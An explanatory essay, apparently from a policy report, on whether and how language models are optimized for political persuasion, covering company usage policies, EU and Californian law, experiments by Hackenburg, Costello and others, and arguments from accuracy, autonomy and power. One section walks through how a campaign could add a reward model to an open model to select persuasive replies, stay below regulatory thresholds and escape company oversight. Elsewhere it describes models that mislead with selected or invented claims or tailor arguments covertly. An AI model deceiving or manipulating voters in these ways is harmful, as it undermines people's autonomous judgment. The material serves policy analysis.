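In the United States, the rule that most directly concerns persuasive chatbots is a California law in force since 2019. It bans using a bot online to influence a vote with the intent to mislead people about whether it is a bot, in order to deceive them about the content of the message. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is artificial is protected from liability, so the law does little about false claims from a chatbot labeled as AI. It also covers votes in elections, not opinions about policy.

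Federal law adds few restrictions. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls apply to AI-generated voices, so a campaign generally needs consent before using one in an automated call. The ruling does not cover text conversations on websites.

Proposals in Washington have focused on deception. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 recommending measures against deceptive election content. OpenAI supports a federal bill that would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill would not stop a campaign from using accurate claims selectively.

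California's law on frontier AI, one of the laws that OpenAI's new framework addresses, concerns catastrophic risks such as mass deaths, not political persuasion.

| Rule | Training or use | Only false claims | True but selective argument | Retrained open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Use, plus training substitute models on its outputs | No | Yes, in campaigning | Only if OpenAI's services help build or run them |
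| Anthropic's usage policy | Use, plus unauthorized training on its outputs | No, misleading claims and hidden sponsors too | If it misleads | Only if Claude helps build or run them |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capabilities of Google's models | No | Possibly, above a high threshold | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 terms | Use, including of retrained versions | Mostly, plus output presented as human | Probably not | Yes, but hard to enforce |
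| EU ban on manipulation | Sale, deployment and use | No | Only if it meets all four conditions | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Development and release of the largest models | No | Yes, as a risk to assess | Not small ones |
| California's bot law | Use | Requires deception about identity and content | Probably not | Yes |

### A campaign that adds a reward model

A campaign that loses access to a company's model may switch to an open-source one. *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* describes a case from January 2024 in which a start-up used OpenAI's platform to build a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate, for a group supporting him. After OpenAI barred the start-up, the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

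A campaign could download the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and add a reward model to choose the most persuasive of 12 draft replies. In the British experiments, adding the reward model raised the small model's persuasive effect by about half.

To copy the British method exactly, the campaign would need an OpenAI model, because Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model from GPT-4o. Using an OpenAI model to choose replies for a public campaign chatbot would break OpenAI's ban on campaigning. OpenAI also prohibits using its models' scores, rankings or rewards to train a model intended as a substitute for its own. The ban on campaigning is the clearer obstacle, because it is debatable whether a campaign's chatbot is such a substitute, and best-of-k selection doesn't train the model that writes the replies.

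Anthropic's rule against training on Claude's outputs without permission is broader, because it has no condition about substitutes. A campaign that only asked Claude to pick the best of 12 finished drafts would not be training anything, but it would still have to follow the rules on misleading claims and hidden sponsors.

The campaign could avoid both companies by training a second open model to score the replies, though it would need its own data on which conversations had changed people's minds. The Llama terms would prohibit this only if the campaign promoted disinformation or presented the chatbot as human.

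The EU's rules for the largest models would not apply either. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Here, that third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If the campaign trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer on 56,283 conversations, as many as the British researchers used, and each had 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, one pass would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The limit is nearly 9,000 times higher.

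Once the chatbot started talking with voters, the EU ban on manipulation and the Californian law could apply. A campaign that identified the chatbot as an AI and kept its claims accurate would probably comply with both. It would not have to report that it had selected replies for their effect on opinions, or measure how many claims were false. If the reward model began to give higher scores to replies with invented statistics, the campaign might not notice, and no AI company could see the conversations and stop them.

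## Whether language models should be optimized for political persuasion

Optimizing a model for political persuasion goes further than telling it which side to argue for. The developer no longer decides what kind of argument the model uses, because training or selection favors whatever moved people before. A campaign could optimize an open model this way and still comply with most current rules, so whether anyone should do it is largely a moral question.

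Critics worry that such a model would manipulate people instead of reasoning with them, so a good deal depends on what counts as manipulation.

### Rational persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist. The paper calls persuasion rational when it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It calls persuasion manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is manipulation that instills false beliefs.

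Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a cap on private rents before a referendum. If it shows a tenant good evidence that rents rose more slowly in cities with a cap, it is persuading her rationally. If it tells her that her neighbors will shun her for voting no, it is manipulating her, even if they would. If it invents an eviction figure that she believes, it has deceived her. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that real conversations often mix these methods. A fitness coach, for instance, may cite good research on exercise and also shame a client about his body.

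Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Michael Klenk argues that it need not be hidden. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes between influence that bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness and influence that counters reason by stirring emotions or desires that conflict with the person's judgment. Peter Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

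Many philosophers object to manipulation because it fails to respect autonomy, a person's ability to reach decisions through their own reasoning. Robert Noggle describes the common view that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. El-Sayed and colleagues call the damage to autonomy a process harm, because it comes from the method of persuasion, whatever the result. An outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harms too. For example, someone persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to it.

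### A rapid stream of true but selected facts

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued only one side, often with many claims at a time, and most of the claims were true. These definitions classify such arguments differently. In the earlier example, the tenant looking for a new home reads five true statistics in favor of a rent cap but is not told that the number of rental homes fell by half.

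| Definition | Do the five statistics count? |
|---|---|
| Manipulation (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes, if leaving out the fall in supply misrepresents the cap and impairs her decision |
| Manipulation (Susser and colleagues) | Only if someone intends the influence, hides it and exploits a weakness in how she decides |
| Manipulation (Blumenthal-Barby) | Not obviously, since she can reason about the facts she has |
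| Deception (Park and colleagues) | Yes, if listeners regularly come away with a false belief about supply |

El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a persuasive technique. They rank its group in the middle for risk, below deception and above personalization. Because every argument has to select facts, they treat selection as manipulative only when it exploits biases to hide the most relevant information or distract from it. For someone who needs a home, the cap's effect on the supply of homes is probably the most relevant fact.

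El-Sayed and colleagues add that an argument in technical language the listener can't understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A long reply packed with statistics might have the same effect, even if each sentence is clear. Speed is a separate problem, but the speed of the model's replies did not by itself prevent participants in these experiments from thinking, because they could reread a message before answering it.

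How the facts persuade the listener matters more. If the tenant weighs each statistic as evidence, the persuasion is at least partly rational, but if she is just impressed by how many there are, the model is exploiting a mental shortcut. Researchers have not yet established which explains why information density persuades, so we can't tell from a transcript full of true facts whether the conversation was manipulative.

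One practical test for manipulation is whether an argument still persuades people who know how the persuader chose it. In the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the persuasive effect fell by about half when people first read a notice about the model's aim and instructions. But such a notice can also make people reject good arguments, so the drop doesn't mean that half the effect was manipulation.

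### The argument from accuracy

One argument against optimization has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Optimization rewards claims for their effect on opinion, whether or not they are true.
2. Listeners mostly can't tell which claims are false.
3. Optimizing a model for persuasion therefore leaves people with more false beliefs.

Developers can answer the claim about rewards by adding a truth constraint. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, even a simple instruction made a model much more accurate, which is a good objection to the idea that a persuasive model has to be inaccurate. But a campaign has little reason to add a constraint that might lose it votes, unless false claims would hurt its reputation or bring penalties from the law or an AI company. Costello and colleagues describe their instruction as a proof of concept, not a safeguard against determined misuse.

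People's sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, which is strong evidence that listeners can't filter out inaccurate claims. They may even prefer the less accurate persuader. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who heard arguments for a theory rated them at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among people who heard arguments against it. They also reported learning more new information (6.15 compared with 5.14 on a 10-point scale), and their trust in AI rose more. Yet the claims they heard averaged 65 for accuracy, compared with 77 for the claims against the theory. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may have liked a model that agreed with them. Either way, a developer who relied on user ratings would not learn that the model was misleading people.

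Human campaigners also mislead people, and listeners are no better at filtering their claims than a model's. In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect of AI persuasion on public knowledge depends on what it replaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

Comparing chatbots with human persuaders is hard because chatbots make many more claims. Suppose a canvasser makes 3 claims, of which 80% are true on average, and a chatbot makes 37, of which 95% are true. The chatbot is more accurate, but its listener hears about 1.9 false claims instead of 0.6, along with 35 true claims instead of 2.4. Whether she ends up better informed depends on which claims she remembers and how much the false ones matter. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a fast stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information", unable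 to tell what matters most. Human inaccuracy is a good reason not to demand perfect accuracy from chatbots, but it doesn't justify training them in a way that might make them less accurate.

### Evidence that chatbots increase political knowledge

The conclusion that false beliefs will grow faces a more direct challenge from Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2026. They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. About 32% of those who used chatbots had asked them about current affairs or politics, which comes to 13% of eligible voters. (When the survey asked people to name their sources of political information, only 9% named chatbots.)

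In the main experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They used either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). They rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects on a seven-point scale before and after their research. Research widened the gap between their agreement with true statements and with false ones by an estimated 0.26 points, compared with the subjects they had not researched.

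The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends well beyond the range of 0.05 either way that Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to count as negligible, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good, although they treat it as evidence that they are. Chatbots might be about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective. They were slightly faster, taking 18 minutes for both subjects instead of 20.

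A second experiment, with 1,711 people, is more relevant to persuasion. Some people used an ordinary GPT-4o, others one told to support their existing beliefs, and others one told to argue for a randomly chosen side. Their knowledge improved about equally with all three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where most of the researchers worked, said that chatbots left people better informed even when prompted to be more persuasive.

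This is good evidence that a chatbot can argue for a side without making people less informed overall, but it is weaker evidence about models optimized for persuasion. The persuasive version of GPT-4o differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions and did not change people's views more, so the experiment did not test an unusually persuasive model.

Averaging could also have hidden one-sided errors. Suppose a model arguing for stricter immigration rules makes people believe more of the statements that favor its side, whether true or false, and fewer of the others. If the statements are politically balanced, the gains and losses in accuracy could cancel out, and the average would show no harm even though each listener's beliefs had become more distorted.

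Other research also suggests that people learn from chatbots. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) describes two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google. But the knowledge may be shallower. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on experiments in which people who learned from AI summaries wrote sparser and less original advice than people who had searched the web.

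Together, these results count against the idea that political conversations with chatbots generally misinform people. The objection about accuracy still applies in a narrower case, when a campaign trains a model to persuade without checking its claims.

### The argument from autonomy

Even a persuader that is always accurate might treat people badly, because it is built to change their opinions rather than help them judge. Suppose two tenants discuss the rent cap with a chatbot optimized for persuasion. One learns how a cap can affect the supply of homes and stays undecided. The other misreads a statistic and switches to supporting the cap. A reward based on opinion change would score the second conversation highly and give no credit for the first.

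Developers can also build chatbots to inform voters rather than persuade them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot version of a voting advice application, a tool that helps voters compare parties' positions with their own. Participants gave a median answer of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. People who already liked AI reported learning more, and self-rated learning is a poor measure of accuracy. The study shows that such a tool is practical and that people like it, but it doesn't show that the tool improves their judgment.

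Defenders of optimization can point out that campaigns have always tried to persuade voters. Campaigns already test advertisements in randomized experiments and run the ones with the largest effects, and few people think this violates voters' autonomy. A voter who opens a candidate's chatbot also knows that it is meant to persuade.

Chatbots differ from advertisements in two important ways. Everyone who sees an advertisement sees the same text, so journalists and opponents can criticize it in public, whereas a chatbot writes a new argument for each voter in private, and nobody else may ever read it. A chatbot can also answer each doubt as it comes up, with no opponent present to respond. These objections to private, one-sided conversations become more serious when optimization makes the conversations more effective. They apply much less to a campaign that uses a reward model to choose the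 wording of a public leaflet.

A more difficult objection is that no chatbot is purely informative. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions, although the facts were accurate and the questions neutral. If informing people also changes their opinions, it is hard to distinguish helping them from persuading them.

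A developer who wants to inform people can still measure how much a model shifts their opinions and try to reduce that shift, while one who optimizes for persuasion tries to increase it. The autonomy argument is therefore strongest against making opinion change the goal, and it holds even if every claim the model makes is true.

### The argument from power

Whoever builds or controls persuasive models can influence which side has the better advocate, and the advantage could be large. In a 2026 comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the position they were assigned supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

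They describe two ways that optimizing language models for political persuasion could concentrate power. Wealthy campaigns, companies and governments could buy the best systems and use them to replace professional persuaders. Companies that supply the models could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access.

Cheap persuasion could also distribute power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues note that small charities and grassroots groups that could never afford to hire a skilled advocate could use a model instead. If both sides of a referendum had equally good models, their efforts might cancel out.

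They cancel out only if both sides reach the same number of similar voters. If the two models are equally persuasive, the net shift in average opinion is roughly:

net shift = (share reached by the yes side − share reached by the no side) × effect per conversation

Suppose the yes side reaches 10% of voters and the no side reaches 5%. If each conversation moves people by 8 points, the difference in reach gives the yes side a net gain of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points across the electorate. If both sides optimize their models and the effect rises to 12 points, the net gain rises to 0.6 points. Better models therefore increase the advantage of reaching more voters, even when both sides have equal access to the models.

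By the same arithmetic, the danger is limited while few people want to talk with political chatbots, as Chen and colleagues found when they advertised one. Large AI companies already have users, so their power as suppliers is harder to dismiss. A company can have this influence without a political plan, since its models may refuse to argue for some positions or argue less accurately for one candidate than for the other.

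Open models would reduce the suppliers' control, since a campaign could run one without a company's permission. But the campaign could also remove any constraint that keeps the model truthful, so a policy that spreads power over persuasion more widely makes accuracy harder to enforce.

### Who holds which position

Companies' rules mostly cover how customers use their models, and few mention optimizing the models for persuasion. Readers have to infer the companies' positions on it from what they allow and do.

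OpenAI comes closest to holding that nobody should optimize models for political persuasion, because it bans campaigning with its models, though the ban covers use, not research. Under a simple prohibition on optimizing for political persuasion, nobody would have to judge which arguments are misleading. But the prohibition would be hard to apply to training, because ordinary improvements can make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it, and it would mainly restrain developers who choose to comply. Someone who thinks other considerations can outweigh the wrong of manipulation would also need a further reason to support a rule with no exceptions.

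A second position allows optimization only for testing. The UK AI Security Institute takes roughly this position in practice. Its researchers helped build the persuasion-trained models in the 2025 British study, which gave the public its best evidence of what such training can do. El-Sayed and colleagues also favor tests with human participants, and were developing tests in which a model tries to persuade people to do harmless things, such as download a fake virus.

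Testing how well models persuade creates its own risk, because someone could use records of which conversations changed people's minds to train persuasive models. The institute therefore does not allow researchers to share transcripts with third parties. For the 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts, out of nearly 19,000 conversations, and the measures they had calculated from the rest. They cite both this risk and the personal data that transcripts often contain.

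The risk is realistic, since the reward model in the 2025 study learned from 56,283 conversations of this kind. But withholding such conversations would mainly keep them from people with little money. Chen and colleagues estimated that a conversation with a paid participant costs $2.39, so collecting that many would cost about $135,000, which is a serious obstacle for a small group but a minor expense for a national campaign.

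Withholding the conversations also hinders research, because outsiders can't reread them to check the fact-checking or look for deceptive tactics that the published measures miss. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training classifiers on highly persuasive conversations to detect manipulation, which would require similar data. The institute could make some of this work possible by letting approved researchers analyze the transcripts on its own computers, if it could do so without exposing personal data.

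Others would allow persuasive models if they are accurate and disclose what they are. Anthropic's usage policy is close to this position. Costello and colleagues' results support the accuracy requirement, though they don't show that it is enough. The usual disclosure may achieve little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A more useful notice would also state whom the chatbot works for, and that its developers trained it or selected its replies to change opinions.

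The fourth position is that campaigns should be free to optimize chatbots for persuasion. Campaigns that treat chatbots like any other tool come closest to holding it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, including a company's case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Using a chatbot doesn't commit a campaign to this view, but a campaign that tests its advertisements has an obvious reason to test its chatbot's replies too. The best argument for this position is distrust of whoever would enforce the alternatives. An accuracy rule gives a company or an official the power to decide which political claims are true, and even professional fact-checkers often disagree.

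### Correcting false beliefs about an election

Persuasion seems easiest to justify when it corrects a clear falsehood. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tried this in *Dialogues on Democracy* with Americans, most of whom had voted for Donald Trump in 2020. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome of that year's presidential election.

In the first study, a model that reasoned with people about their own explanations reduced this belief by 2.5 points more than a model that contradicted them without giving reasons. In the second, it reduced the belief by 2.8 points more than a conversation about cats and dogs. These effects are far smaller than the 12-point reductions among people who were merely unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the second study, a model that only contradicted people, without using facts, reduced the belief by about as much (3.3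 points). But only the reasoned conversation clearly reduced people's confidence in their specific claim about the election, by 3.1 points.

The first study also included a model that was given a summary of each person's values and told to fit its arguments to them without making it obvious that it knew them. This is hidden influence in support of a true conclusion, though Susser and colleagues might not call it manipulation, since a person's values are not a weakness in their decision-making. The model was not clearly more persuasive than the one without the summary, so a rule requiring openness would have reduced persuasiveness little here.

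A complete ban on optimization would rule out efforts to enlarge these small corrections. But a government that had rigged an election could use the same system to convince voters that the vote was fair. An exception for corrections is therefore safer if someone independent of the winner, such as a court or an outside election observer, has established the facts, and if the model has to show people the evidence.

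### A public health campaign

Consent makes some health campaigns easier to defend. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people sign up for persuasion when they want help with things like managing their weight. A smoker who asks a chatbot to keep him from smoking has chosen the goal himself, so optimizing the chatbot for that goal can support his autonomy.

A vaccination campaign that contacts people who never asked for it is more like a political campaign. If developers reward a model only for the number of people who say they will get vaccinated, training may teach it to leave out rare side effects. Even if every remaining claim were true and the vaccine were a good choice for almost everyone, someone with a dangerous allergy to an ingredient would not learn the fact that mattered most to them. Accuracy limits would therefore have to prohibit leaving out important risks as well as making false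 statements. Developers could instead reward the model for how well people understand the benefits and risks, and measure vaccination separately. This might persuade fewer people, which is a serious drawback during an epidemic.

### A ballot measure

A referendum on a rent cap may have no correct answer to steer people toward, because tenants, landlords and people looking for homes have different interests and the evidence may be mixed. Voters also tend to know less about ballot measures than about presidential candidates, so optimizing models for persuasion might have the most effect in this kind of vote.

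Requiring accuracy would stop both sides from inventing figures, but each could still present five true statistics and leave out a sixth that weakens its case. Giving both sides the same model would help only if they could reach similar numbers of voters. An official chatbot that gave the best case for each side would serve voters better than two optimized advocates, though someone would have to make sure that both cases were equally strong. Unrestricted optimization is hardest to defend here, because it would favor the side with more reach even though there is no reason to think that side is right.

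### A candidate's chatbot

A chatbot that openly represents a candidate has more justification for arguing for one side, because voters know whose interests it serves and can hold the candidate responsible for what it tells them. OpenAI's rules would prohibit such a chatbot, while Anthropic's would apparently allow an honest one. The chatbot's statements about the candidate's plans would be easier to check than its predictions about what those plans would achieve, because the campaign can publish the plans in advance.

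Optimizing a campaign chatbot for persuasion could give voters conflicting impressions of a policy that outsiders would struggle to detect. A chatbot trained with a reward model might stress the candidate's support for a rent cap to tenants and the exemptions to landlords, because each group responds well to that emphasis. Both accounts could be accurate, yet the two groups could come away expecting different policies. If both versions were on a website, a journalist could compare them. With a chatbot, the campaign would have to let outsiders inspect its conversations, and voters may not want strangers to read what they told it.
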